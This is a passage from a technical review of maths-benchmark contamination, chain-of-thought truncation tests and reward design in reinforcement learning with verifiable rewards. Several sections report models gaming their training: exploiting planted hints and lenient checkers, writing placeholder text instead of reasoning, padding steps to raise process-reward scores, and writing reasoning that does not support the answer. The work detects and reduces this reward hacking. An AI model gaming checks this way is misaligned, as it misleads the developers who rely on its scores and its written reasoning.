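The logit of a score p is log(p/(1 − p)). If later models had memorised the contest, they should do better on it than their MATH-500 scores predict, which would make γ positive. The estimate was positive but not statistically significant (p-value = 0.15). The paper found no clear sign of inflated scores overall but could not exclude a modest effect. Even a significant result would have been ambiguous, because newer models may have improved more on hard contest problems than on MATH-500 without memorising them.

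Small tests make all such comparisons uncertain. If a model answers each problem once and is right about half the time, its score on 30 problems has a standard error of 9 points. The difference between its scores on two such tests has a standard error of 13 points, so a gap must reach about 25 points before it is clearly more than chance. For a 10-point gap to be as clear, each test would need about 190 problems. Asking the model the same 30 questions many times reduces the error from randomness in its answers, but not the error from a few unusually easy or hard problems.

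### Old problems with changes

Researchers can also alter existing problems and compare a model's scores on the original and altered versions. The table shows four alterations of the invented problem about 5 red and 7 blue balls, in which the probability of drawing two red balls is 5/33.

| Alteration | New question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same question about marbles in a bag | 5/33 |
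| Translation | The same question in French | 5/33 |
| New numbers | The same question with 4 red and 9 blue balls | 1/13 |
| Reversal | A box holds some red balls and 7 blue ones, and the probability of drawing two reds is 5/33. How many are red? | 5 |

A model that remembers only "5/33" might still answer the first two correctly but should fail the others. *ReverseMath* (2026) generates new problems automatically by reversing existing ones. It hides one of the numbers in a problem, supplies the original answer and asks for the hidden number. Its survey of earlier work includes GSM-Symbolic, which turns problems into templates with changeable numbers, and Math-Perturb, for which people rewrote problems by hand.

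*RePro* (2026) tested models on original MATH problems and on rewritten versions that had passed checks on both the question and the answer. Many models, especially small ones, did worse on the rewritten problems. Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1 points on the easiest difficulty level, 12.0 on the second and 10.5 on the third, while Llama-3.2-3B lost up to 15.1. Other models improved, often because the new wording was clearer or relied less on a diagram.

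A drop like Qwen2-1.5B's is consistent with memorisation, but a small model may also be sensitive to wording. The size of the drop barely correlated with how much the text or numbers had changed, and only weakly with the complexity of the solution. Harder rewrites are therefore unlikely to explain most of the loss, but these correlations do not show that memorisation caused it.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) warns that changing a problem's numbers can also change its difficulty. In the perfect-power problem, replacing 2²⁴ with 2²³ leaves only one suitable n, because 23 is prime. Replacing it with 2⁷²⁰ gives 29, and the model has to count the divisors of 720 instead of 24. For a fair comparison, the altered problem should take about as much work as the original.

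*Beyond Compression* (2026) has a design that could separate memorisation from sensitivity to changes in a problem. It uses 100 problems, 40 from the 2023 AMC and 30 each from the 2025 and 2026 AIMEs. Each problem has three paraphrases, three versions with new numbers and five translations, and the model attempts every version at least 16 times. If the changes themselves make problems harder for the model, scores should fall on both old and new contests. A larger fall on contests that could have been in the model's training data would suggest memorisation. However, the AMC is easier than the AIME, so the same change could affect scores on the two differently.

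Variants of benchmark problems, with different names, numbers or settings, can also leak into training data. *DVD* (2026) found that detectors based on perplexity do poorly on this kind of contamination, because changing a few words is enough to alter the model's probabilities. A model trained on many variants of a problem may also do well on both the original and a new variant, so comparing its scores on the two would not reveal the contamination.

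### How soon a new test becomes old

Contest problems usually become public as soon as the contest ends, so they can enter the training data of the next models within months. This happened with the 2025 AIME and Claude Opus 4.5.

Some contest problems are not entirely new even on the day of the contest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) reports that MathArena found similar versions of several 2025 AIME problems that were online before the contest. The paper uses the 2025 and 2026 AIME as clean controls for the partial-prompt test, but because of this overlap it also reports the 2026 results separately. None of its seven models completed more than one of the 30 problems from 2026 exactly, as expected for unseen problems.

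MathArena has retired its competition benchmarks because the best models solve nearly every problem and because of concerns about contamination. Its replacement for final-answer contests, ArXivMath, uses questions from newly published research papers. Each monthly edition leaves the active set after three months. Language models draft the questions and check that neither the wording nor earlier work gives away the answer, and a person reviews them. The models being tested can run calculations but have no internet access.

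Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model almost always scores about the same on editions from before and after its release, which suggests that contamination has had little effect so far. However, differences in difficulty between editions could hide a small effect. All five models in their main results scored 1 to 19 points lower in October 2026 than in September, so the October questions were probably harder.

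Each edition costs about $100 in model use to produce and takes a day of human review. The team also has to pay to run the models on it, and skipped the July 2026 edition for lack of funds.

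## Testing whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

A truncation test directly examines whether a model used the reasoning it wrote in a particular response, which its score on new problems does not show. The researcher cuts off a finished chain of thought partway through, adds the marker that ends the reasoning, and makes the model answer immediately. Repeating this with later and later cuts shows how early the model settles on its final answer. Lanham and colleagues used early answers like these in 2023 to study whether models rely on their written reasoning.

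The table gives invented probabilities of a right answer at five cuts.

| Share of the reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived answer | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Recalled answer | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

An answer that the model derives becomes likely only once the text contains most of the work, whereas a recalled answer is likely from the start, as in the direct-answer probe of Mang and colleagues, and the reasoning hardly changes its probability. The two cases look alike when the full reasoning is included.

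Tracking the answer through the text can also expose a response whose written reasoning leads to a different answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a multiple-choice science question that Llama 3.1 8B answered in 15 steps. Readings of the model's internal activity gave the right option a probability of at least 0.89 throughout, but the written calculation arrived at 0.5 m/s instead of the correct 1.58 m/s.

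### TRACE and its planted loopholes

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, turned the truncation test into a detector called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). At each cut they force an answer, several times in mathematics, and calculate the average reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept. For the derived answer above, joining the points with straight lines gives

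0.25 × (0.02/2 + 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.80 + 0.98/2) ≈ 0.41

and for the recalled answer 0.93. The detector flags a response if its score exceeds the average score of the same model before reinforcement learning.

To test the detector on known cases, the researchers planted loopholes in the training problems.

| | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The right answer stands before the problem, disguised as the problem's number | Any negative answer passes |
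| Programming | The prompt contains a working solution and an instruction not to use it | Any program containing "else" passes |

Researchers trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with a loophole until the models earned more reward than copies trained without it. To confirm that a model had used a hint in the prompt, the researchers replaced the hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model now failed.

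In one problem, a horse moves like a chess knight, starting on a white square and eventually returning to it. It gains two carrots whenever it lands on a black square and gives up one for every move. Every second move lands on black, so the gains and losses are equal and the answer is 0. The model calculated that the horse gained 128 carrots and gave up 126, leaving 2, and wrote that such a path was possible. It then answered 0, the number placed before the problem. The answer doesn't follow from the working, as with the boxed 237 in the Claude transcript, but here the cause is known.

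Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with monitors, which are language models that classify the written reasoning as genuine or not. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. They report a gain of more than 65% over a 72-billion-parameter monitor in mathematics and more than 30% over a 32-billion-parameter monitor in programming. In one test of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with hints, TRACE came close to 1.0 in mathematics, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor below 0.1. TRACE still rose above 0.8 when only about a quarter of the mathematics problems carried a hint.

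Some of this advantage comes from the choice of loopholes. Models that had learned to exploit the negative-answer loophole often reasoned normally and then put a minus sign before the result. A monitor told to compare the final answer with the last line of working should catch that. The large monitor also did better when the hint was a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, because the model then tended to write the calculation out. TRACE is no longer the only detector of its kind. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports better detection than strong baselines in mathematics, code and logic, using the model's internal gradients instead of its text.

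### Why a memorised answer may look different

A planted hint works on every problem that contains it, so the model can learn the single rule of copying the number. A memorised answer is stored in the parameters, and the model may recall it in some attempts but not in others. The curve for a memorised answer might therefore start at 0.3 instead of 0.9. It might also rise after a few sentences that only restate the problem, if the restatement helps the model retrieve the answer.

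TRACE's threshold is based on the assumption that the model did not take shortcuts before reinforcement learning. That is reasonable for a loophole planted during reinforcement learning, but Qwen models had already memorised many benchmark problems in pretraining. If they also recalled training problems from the same sources, the threshold would be higher and the detector would miss some of that recall. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the equivalent problem for models that already exploit hints, and suggest setting the threshold on a small set of problems believed to be free of loopholes. For memorisation, the threshold could be set on problems written after pretraining.

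A researcher also cannot disable a memorised answer to find out which responses depended on it, as they can by replacing a hint. The results therefore show that TRACE detects answers available from the prompt or accepted by a faulty checker, but the experiments do not test how well it detects answers recalled from pretraining.

In a side experiment, the researchers sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and gave both groups to a language model, which found the disguised answers. Sorting responses to an ordinary training set in the same way could show whether the problems answered early are mainly old and widely published ones.

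### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked what RLVR does to the link between reasoning and answer when nobody has planted a loophole. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), resembles TRACE but follows the model's own final answer, right or wrong. Let pₖ be the probability of that answer after the first k tokens of the reasoning, and pₙ its probability after all n tokens. Then

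CIR = (1/n) × Σ JS(pₖ, pₙ), with k running from 1 to n

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, this answer or any other, so

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With base-2 logarithms and cuts at every quarter, the derived answer in the invented example has a CIR of 0.32 and the recalled one 0.01. A low CIR therefore corresponds to a high TRACE score.

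The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), concerns the reader. A program deletes the final answer wherever it appears in the reasoning. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, then follows the remaining text to an answer twice, once with the question and once without it:

SR = 1 if the two answers agree, and 0 otherwise

If the reasoning is complete, the question should add no information about the answer. Yu and colleagues point out that this measure is lenient, because a text can pass without containing every necessary step.

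During GRPO training of Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers, CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the reasoning hardly changed the answer. Scores that started low seldom recovered. On futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, a Llama model ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions, in place of reasoning.

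If the reasoning contributes nothing, a model should learn as well without it. Yu and colleagues tested this by training other copies of the model to answer directly. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the copies that wrote reasoning scored an average of 5.3 percentage points lower than those that answered directly. On tasks with a higher score on either measure, they scored 18 points higher. This is good evidence that a low score identifies reasoning the model does not need.

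CIR did not fall on 21 tasks, so the counts do not show that RLVR usually weakens the link between the written reasoning and the answer. Both measures rose reliably where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, but smaller improvements often came with a decline. One possible reason is that a model can learn to do a simple operation, such as rotating a small grid, without writing out the steps.

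Competition mathematics gave the opposite result from the low-scoring puzzles. On the hardest level of MATH, training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. In the TRACE experiments, a model trained with GRPO on mathematics without loopholes also came to depend more on its reasoning. Answer-only rewards are most common for this kind of problem, and the evidence so far is more favourable here than the paper's title suggests.

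But an answer can depend on written reasoning that is invalid. Yu and colleagues print a response from the MATH run to illustrate the improvement. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 3 × 3/2 = 4.5. The trained model instead described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), two of which lie outside the region. It multiplied half the base of 6 by a height of 1.5 and also got 4.5. The response is a flawed positive, even though a reader can follow the text to the answer and the model may have needed the text to get there.

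### Training the model to use its reasoning

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. For the first, they chose eight tasks with CIR and SR close to zero and collected worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the reasoning in a few of these solutions, leaving out the final answers, and then applied RLVR as before.

| Worked solutions used first | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
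|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without worked solutions to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The solutions may have taught the model how to do the tasks as well as how to write about them, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

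The second remedy needs no worked solutions. It adds CIR or SR to the reward for each rollout:

reward = answer reward + weight × (CIR or SR)

A weight of 1 worked best. To save computation, the researchers estimated CIR from ten cuts. Training on either measure generally raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer reward alone. A model could raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also used a stricter version that first removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained.

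Some of the resulting text is still wrong. One response from a model trained with the SR reward concluded that the string 11111000000 could not be rearranged so that its digits alternate, although three swaps produce 01010101010. Another response to the same kind of puzzle, from a model trained with the CIR reward, filled two lists with apparently arbitrary numbers and gave 557 as the answer. Neither measure checks whether a step is true, which is what process rewards are meant to do.

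*CRoS* (2026) raises a more basic objection to rewards based on truncation. Cutting the text removes information as well as reasoning, so a model can raise its score by leaving useful information out of its text, which makes its early answers closer to guesses. In the paper's experiments, 27% and 30% of the chains of thought explicitly derived the answer after training with two such rewards, one of them CIR, compared with 74% after training with the paper's own reward. This conflicts with Yu and colleagues' results, in which an automatic judge found more concrete steps and calculations after training with CIR. The two papers may have used different tasks and judges, but when CIR rises during training, the text evidently still needs a separate check.

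Wang and colleagues anticipated a similar problem with their own measure. They expect, but did not test, that a model penalised for early answers during training would learn to take the shortcut only when the full reasoning was present, so the test would no longer detect it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead trains models so that information about the answer has to pass through the written reasoning. It reports that shortcuts became more visible in the text in experiments that included hinted arithmetic and DAPO-Math.

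### What an early answer proves about memorisation

An early answer shows that the model could produce it without the rest of the text. As with the direct-answer probe, the model may have guessed or silently calculated the answer instead of remembering it. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the low scores on ReasoningGym, for example, because programs generate those puzzles in large numbers.

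Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Theater* that how early a model settles on an answer depends heavily on the difficulty of the question. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, settled early on general-knowledge questions that mainly require recall. On the harder questions of GPQA-Diamond, their forced answers began near chance and improved gradually with the reasoning. Larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family also settled earlier than smaller ones on the same questions, so a more capable model can look more like one that has memorised the test.

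Models also often keep writing after they have solved a problem. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. On mathematics problems with numerical answers, this answer never changed in 8% to 31% of cases, depending on the model, and 25% to 50% of the reasoning came after the last change. They saw a similar pattern on three harder tests, including the 2026 AIME, which is newer than the models. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often settle on a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. If a model derives an answer in the first 40% of its text and spends the rest checking it, its TRACE score is about 0.6 even though it did not recall the answer.

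Comparing original problems with altered ones helps to separate memory from ability. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) removed the reasoning and compared each problem with a reworded version that had new numbers of similar size. People judged the two versions equally hard in 94 of 100 pairs from MATH. The table shows how often a Qwen2.5-Math model answered correctly with no written reasoning.

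| Problems | Original | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| MATH training problems, known to be in the model's training data | 49.3% | 31.3% |
| MATH-500 | 34.0% | 32.4% |
| GSM1K, published after the model's training data ended | 23.3% | 22.2% |

The 18-point gap in the first row is good evidence that training on those problems made them easier to answer directly. With full reasoning, such gaps can disappear. On GSM8K training problems, the model solved 95.8% of the originals and 96.2% of the twins. But it also answered nearly a third of the MATH twins correctly with no reasoning. If the twins were as hard as the originals, a correct immediate answer came more often from ability or luck than from familiarity, even on problems from the training data.

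The MATH-500 row shows the opposite limitation, which is that memorisation can go undetected. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the wording of many of those problems, yet the related model in this test answered the originals only slightly more often than the twins. It did give the right answers higher probabilities on the originals, so familiarity had some effect. A model can have memorised a problem's text, or even its published solution, without being able to state the answer immediately. If it has to recite the solution line by line to reach the answer, that answer will become likely only near the end, and the truncation curve will look like that of a genuine derivation.

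## Rewarding and constraining the reasoning itself

Developers who want the reward to depend on the reasoning can check as little as the tags around it or as much as every inference in it. The table shows how six kinds of check would probably treat two rollouts for the perfect-power problem. One rollout restates the problem and jumps to a remembered answer, 7, and the other recites a full published solution.

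| What the check requires besides a right answer | What does the checking | Jump to a remembered 7 | Recited solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prescribed tags or sections | A simple program | Passes | Passes |
| Better steps than other right rollouts | A process reward model, used as a filter | Often dropped | Passes |
| No flaw in the reasoning | A language model | Earns less | Passes |
| Criteria written for this problem | A language model with a rubric | Scores low | Passes |
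| A complete written proof | A language model that grades proofs | Fails | Passes |
| A formal proof | Lean, a proof-checking program | Fails | Passes if the recalled proof is formal |

Every check on validity accepts a full solution recited from memory, because its steps are sound. The methods differ in how well they stop guesses and answers recalled without a derivation, and in how easily a model can satisfy them without improving its reasoning.

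### Format rules

A format rule uses a program that searches for fixed strings. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used one while training a model to grade proofs. The model had to introduce its evaluation with a set phrase and put its score in a box. The reward multiplied the result of this format check by the accuracy of the score, so omitting the phrase or the box reduced it to zero. A rule can also require an extra step. When training a model to write proofs, the same researchers required it to follow each proof with an assessment of its own work.

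Such rules make responses easy to process, but they do not check whether the required section contains any reasoning. The Llama model that wrote "reasoning process here" instead of solving futoshiki puzzles would satisfy a rule that checks only for tags.

### Scores for individual steps

A process reward model is a network that reads a solution up to a given step and scores that step. People can provide its training labels by marking each step right or wrong. A cheaper method is to sample several continuations from each step and use the share that reach the right answer as the label. This has the same problem as answer-only rewards, because a model that has memorised the answer can reach it even from a bad step, which then gets a good label.

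Adding step scores directly to the reward can lower accuracy. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) averaged the step scores of each response and added them to the answer reward. Responses grew longer and more repetitive, because extra steps that scored well raised the average. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 49.9% after training on answers alone. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 23.6% to 15.7%.

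To discourage jumps in the reasoning, Ding and colleagues tried a different formula that rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error. But their model learned to write only the steps it was confident about and skip the others.

Step scores can also favour style over logic. In one experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, researchers used GRPO to train a model to raise its score from a process reward model. Rephrasing the model's responses then removed 43% of the gain in reward. More generally, models in training can learn to write text that scores highly with a learned judge without doing the work the judge is supposed to reward.

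A developer who has a reference solution can score the steps without a judge. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026), Palandye, Glick and Kaul trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, using a program to compare each calculation with those in the reference solution. The process reward was the share of steps that matched, reduced if the response had more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. They also combined this reward with the usual answer reward. The paper reports accuracy on all 1,319 test questions and assesses the reasoning on 45 of them.

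| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.75% | 40% | 77% |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.30% | – | – |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.40% | – | – |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.10% | 60% | 84% |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 22% | 64% |

In the paper's detailed results, the steps-only model produced fewer valid solutions than the answer-only model, about 10 against 18 on 45 questions. Its solution lengths also differed more from the reference, by 6.49 steps on average compared with 3.64. These results contradict the abstract, which reports that the steps-only model had more valid steps and solution lengths closer to the reference. The difference in validity is uncertain because the sample is small. The accuracy gain was measured on many more questions, but repeated training runs would be needed to show how much of it was due to chance.

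Rewarding a model for matching the steps of a reference solution also rewards memorisation, because a model that recites the published solution matches every step, while one that finds another valid method may match few.

### Dropping rollouts with poor steps

Ye and colleagues found a safer use for step scores. Their Process Consistency Filter (PROF) uses the scores to decide which rollouts the model trains on, but leaves the rewards unchanged:

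1. The model writes more rollouts than it needs, such as 16 for an update that uses 8. The checker marks each answer right or wrong.
2. A process reward model scores the steps, and a program averages the scores for each rollout. It subtracts a penalty if a rollout has only one step or too many.
3. The program decides how many right and wrong rollouts to keep, making the two numbers as equal as possible.
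4. It keeps the right rollouts with the highest averages. One version chooses the wrong rollouts at random, and another keeps those with the weakest steps.
5. The model trains on the rollouts that remain, with the usual reward for the answer.

If six of the 16 rollouts are right, the program keeps four right and four wrong ones, so it drops the two right rollouts with the worst steps. If only three are right, it keeps all three and adds five wrong ones. The filter therefore keeps any lucky guess on a problem that the model rarely gets right, and flawed reasoning is most common on such problems.

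The filter is also imprecise. In a sample of 2,000 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, Anthropic's Claude judged 26.3% of those with right answers to have flawed reasoning. When the researchers dropped the half of the right answers with the lowest step scores, they removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from dropping half at random. Out of 100 right answers, the filter would drop about 17 flawed and 33 sound ones, reducing the flawed share from 26% to about 18%.

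Training with the filter still improved accuracy. The better version raised the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.9% to 51.7%, for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 37.2% to 40.2%, and for Llama-3.2-3B from 23.6% to 25.4%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Claude found flawed reasoning behind 6% of the right answers after training with PROF and 8% after ordinary GRPO. Most of the fall from 26% therefore happened without the filter, though the 26% figure came from a different set of responses.

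PROF is harder to game than a reward that includes the step scores. A rollout with inflated scores may be kept for the update, but its reward is no higher than that of any other correct answer. Some incentive to inflate the scores remains, because training reinforces only rollouts that pass the filter.

### Lower rewards for flawed right answers

A filter removes a flawed rollout from the update, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. Lowering the rollout's reward can encourage or discourage it, depending on the rest of the group. Suppose three of eight rollouts contain valid solutions, one has a right answer with flawed reasoning, and four have wrong answers. With answer-only rewards, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so all four right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1.

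Now suppose a judge notices the flaw and the flawed rollout gets 0.3 instead of 1:

mean = (3 × 1 + 0.3) ÷ 8 = 0.4125

variance = (3 × 1² + 0.3²) ÷ 8 − 0.4125² ≈ 0.216

standard deviation ≈ 0.465

| Rollouts | Reward | Calculation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 valid solutions | 1 | (1 − 0.4125) ÷ 0.465 | +1.26 |
| 1 flawed right answer | 0.3 | (0.3 − 0.4125) ÷ 0.465 | −0.24 |
| 4 wrong answers | 0 | (0 − 0.4125) ÷ 0.465 | −0.89 |

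The flawed rollout's reward of 0.3 is positive but below the group's mean, so its advantage is negative. Training makes this rollout less likely, though it discourages the wrong answers more.

The lower reward has no effect if the flawed rollout is the only one of the eight with a right answer. The mean is then 0.0375 and the standard deviation about 0.099, so the rollout's advantage is +2.65, the same as with a reward of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. *Olmo 3*'s formula omits this division, so the lower reward would reduce the advantage from +0.875 to +0.26.

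Ding and colleagues' algorithm, FAPO, makes use of this behaviour. It gives 1 for a valid solution, 0 for a flawed right answer and −1 for a wrong answer. If α is the share of valid solutions in the group and β the share of wrong answers, the mean reward is α − β. A flawed right answer therefore has a positive advantage while wrong answers outnumber valid solutions, and a negative one once valid solutions are more common. With three valid solutions, one flawed right answer and four wrong answers, the flawed answer's advantage is +0.13. If one of the wrong answers becomes a valid solution, that advantage falls to −0.13. The switch happens separately for each problem, so the model can still learn from a lucky answer to a hard problem after training has begun to discourage shortcuts on easier ones.

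Running a large judge on every rollout would be slow, so the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to find flaws, using labels from Qwen3-32B. A judge that only answers yes or no can guess correctly without finding the error, so they also had it predict the position of the first error and reduced its reward according to how far off it was. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 4 and the judge predicts step 7, its reward is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. On labelled solutions, the trained judge found 91.4% of the flawed ones, and 87.5% of those it flagged were actually flawed. The judge added less than 20% to the training time.

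The table compares Qwen2.5-32B after ordinary training and after training with FAPO.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share of right answers, ordinary | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

The flawed share fell least on the multiple-choice test, where guessing is easiest. Qwen3-32B both measured these shares and labelled the data for the smaller judge, so the two models may miss the same kinds of error. People checked 60 right answers from each model and found flaws in 15 after ordinary training and 9 after FAPO. This agrees with the automatic result, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

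Ding and colleagues also varied the penalty for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If rewards are rescaled so that a wrong answer earns 0 and a valid solution earns 1, the default reward for a flawed right answer is 1/2. The model scored 32.1 with no penalty, 34.6 with a reward of 2/3, 36.8 with the default and 39.6 with a reward of 1/3. The last setting is close to the 0.3 in the worked example. Under it, training discourages flawed answers once there are more than half as many valid solutions as wrong answers. If further runs confirm the pattern, the default encourages flawed answers for longer than they are useful.

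A judge can also rank the right answers instead of scoring each one. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) used this method for problems with images. With three right answers and no ties, the best earns 1.5, the second 1 and the worst 0.5, while wrong answers earn 0. They also measured a stricter accuracy, which excluded responses whose reasoning did not support the boxed answer. Answer-only training raised ordinary accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6%, but stricter accuracy only from 47.3% to 47.4%. Stricter accuracy was 54.7% with ranking, 52.3% when the judge scored each response separately, and 46.8% with a process reward model.

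Ranking needs no absolute standard, but it cannot mark every right answer in a group as bad. If a group has three right answers and all are guesses, the most convincing one still earns a reward of 1.5.

### Rubrics for each problem

A judge needs less mathematical ability if someone has already listed what a good solution must contain. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general formula for a rubric with K criteria:

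reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here s is the score on a criterion and w is its weight. A rubric for the perfect-power problem might give 0.4 for showing that n must divide 24, 0.3 for listing the divisors and 0.3 for excluding 1. A rollout that gives the answer 7 without any reasoning would earn nothing, while one that finds all eight divisors but doesn't exclude 1 would earn 0.7. An answer-only reward would score the first rollout higher because 7 is correct.

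Mang and colleagues built their Rubric Reward Model to penalise the kinds of flaw they had catalogued. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with criteria such as checking that a divisor is not zero or explicitly linking one step to the next. The rubrics had to allow any valid method. The researchers discarded problems on which Gemini's own answer differed from the reference. Gemini then used the rubrics to score a varied set of responses from 0 to 10, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reproduce the scores.

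The resulting judge was better at finding flawed positives than the alternatives tested, with an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.38 for a process reward model and 0.55 for a Qwen3 model with a general list of flaws. But 17.6% of the right answers it gave the full 10 points still had flawed reasoning.

The researchers then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems, one with the answer-only reward and the other with the rubric score instead. They used PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a second network's estimate rather than a group average.

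| Result on AIME 2024 with 1,024 attempts | Answer-only reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| At least one right answer with valid reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |

Across the tests, miracle steps, which are unexplained jumps to a correct expression, fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Unchecked preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because writing more steps gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

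Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the training data and judged which final solutions were valid. The researchers compared its verdicts with human ones and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model. But that model reached the right answer on more problems, which gave Gemini more opportunities to accept a flawed solution. The experiment also does not show how much of the benefit came from the rubrics and how much from learning from Gemini. The researchers considered it too expensive to test this by having Gemini score solutions without rubrics.

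A model may write fewer miracle steps and still recall answers just as often. Remembering the answer makes it easier to find a derivation that leads there, and the rubric rewards that derivation in full if its steps are sound. Repeating the comparison on contests newer than the model would show how much of the improvement remains when the model has no answers to remember.

### Grades for complete proofs

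A model trained on problems that ask for a proof has no short answer to guess. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 olympiad-style proof problems. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a 7-point marking scheme for each problem. One scheme gives 1 point for stating or proving an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic. It also lists claims that earn nothing and errors that limit the total. During training, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, used these schemes to grade the model's proofs.

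Partial credit can still reward some guesses. Under the scheme above, a model can earn 1 point for stating the inequality without proving it. If the other 15 rollouts in the group earn nothing, GRPO gives the guess an advantage of √15 ≈ +3.87, the same as it would give a complete proof in its place. This may help early in training if the inequality is the right place to start.

The finished model scored 40% in a single attempt on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems. With a procedure that lets it summarise and revise its work over up to 2 million tokens, it scored 57%, close to Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of grading proofs, because the model had first learned from proofs generated by DeepSeekMath-V2.

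The training problems came from public forums and official contest solutions, so many of the proofs may already have been in the base model's training data. To avoid training on test problems, Qu and colleagues excluded problems from 2025 contests and searched for text similar to two proof benchmarks. They also dropped training problems on which the base model already averaged at least 70%. This filter, like the similar one in *Olmo 3*, leaves in problems whose proofs the model has partly memorised, and an occasional memorised proof could earn all 7 points.

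DeepSeekMath-V2 grades proofs without a marking scheme for each problem. Shao, Luo and colleagues asked mathematicians to grade proofs as 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound overall with minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fundamentally flawed. They then trained a verifier model to list a proof's faults and predict its grade. If the verifier predicts g and the mathematicians gave s, its reward is 1 − |g − s|.

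This reward had the same weakness as an answer-only reward. A verifier could earn the full reward for giving a bad proof the right grade even if it reported faults that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's score. The checking model's average score for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of grading accuracy.

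The proof-writing model earned 76% of its reward from the verifier's grade and 24% from assessing its own proof accurately. The table covers the case where the model's response has the right format and the checking model accepts its reasons.

| Verifier's grade | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that cannot prove the theorem therefore earns more by saying so than by bluffing.

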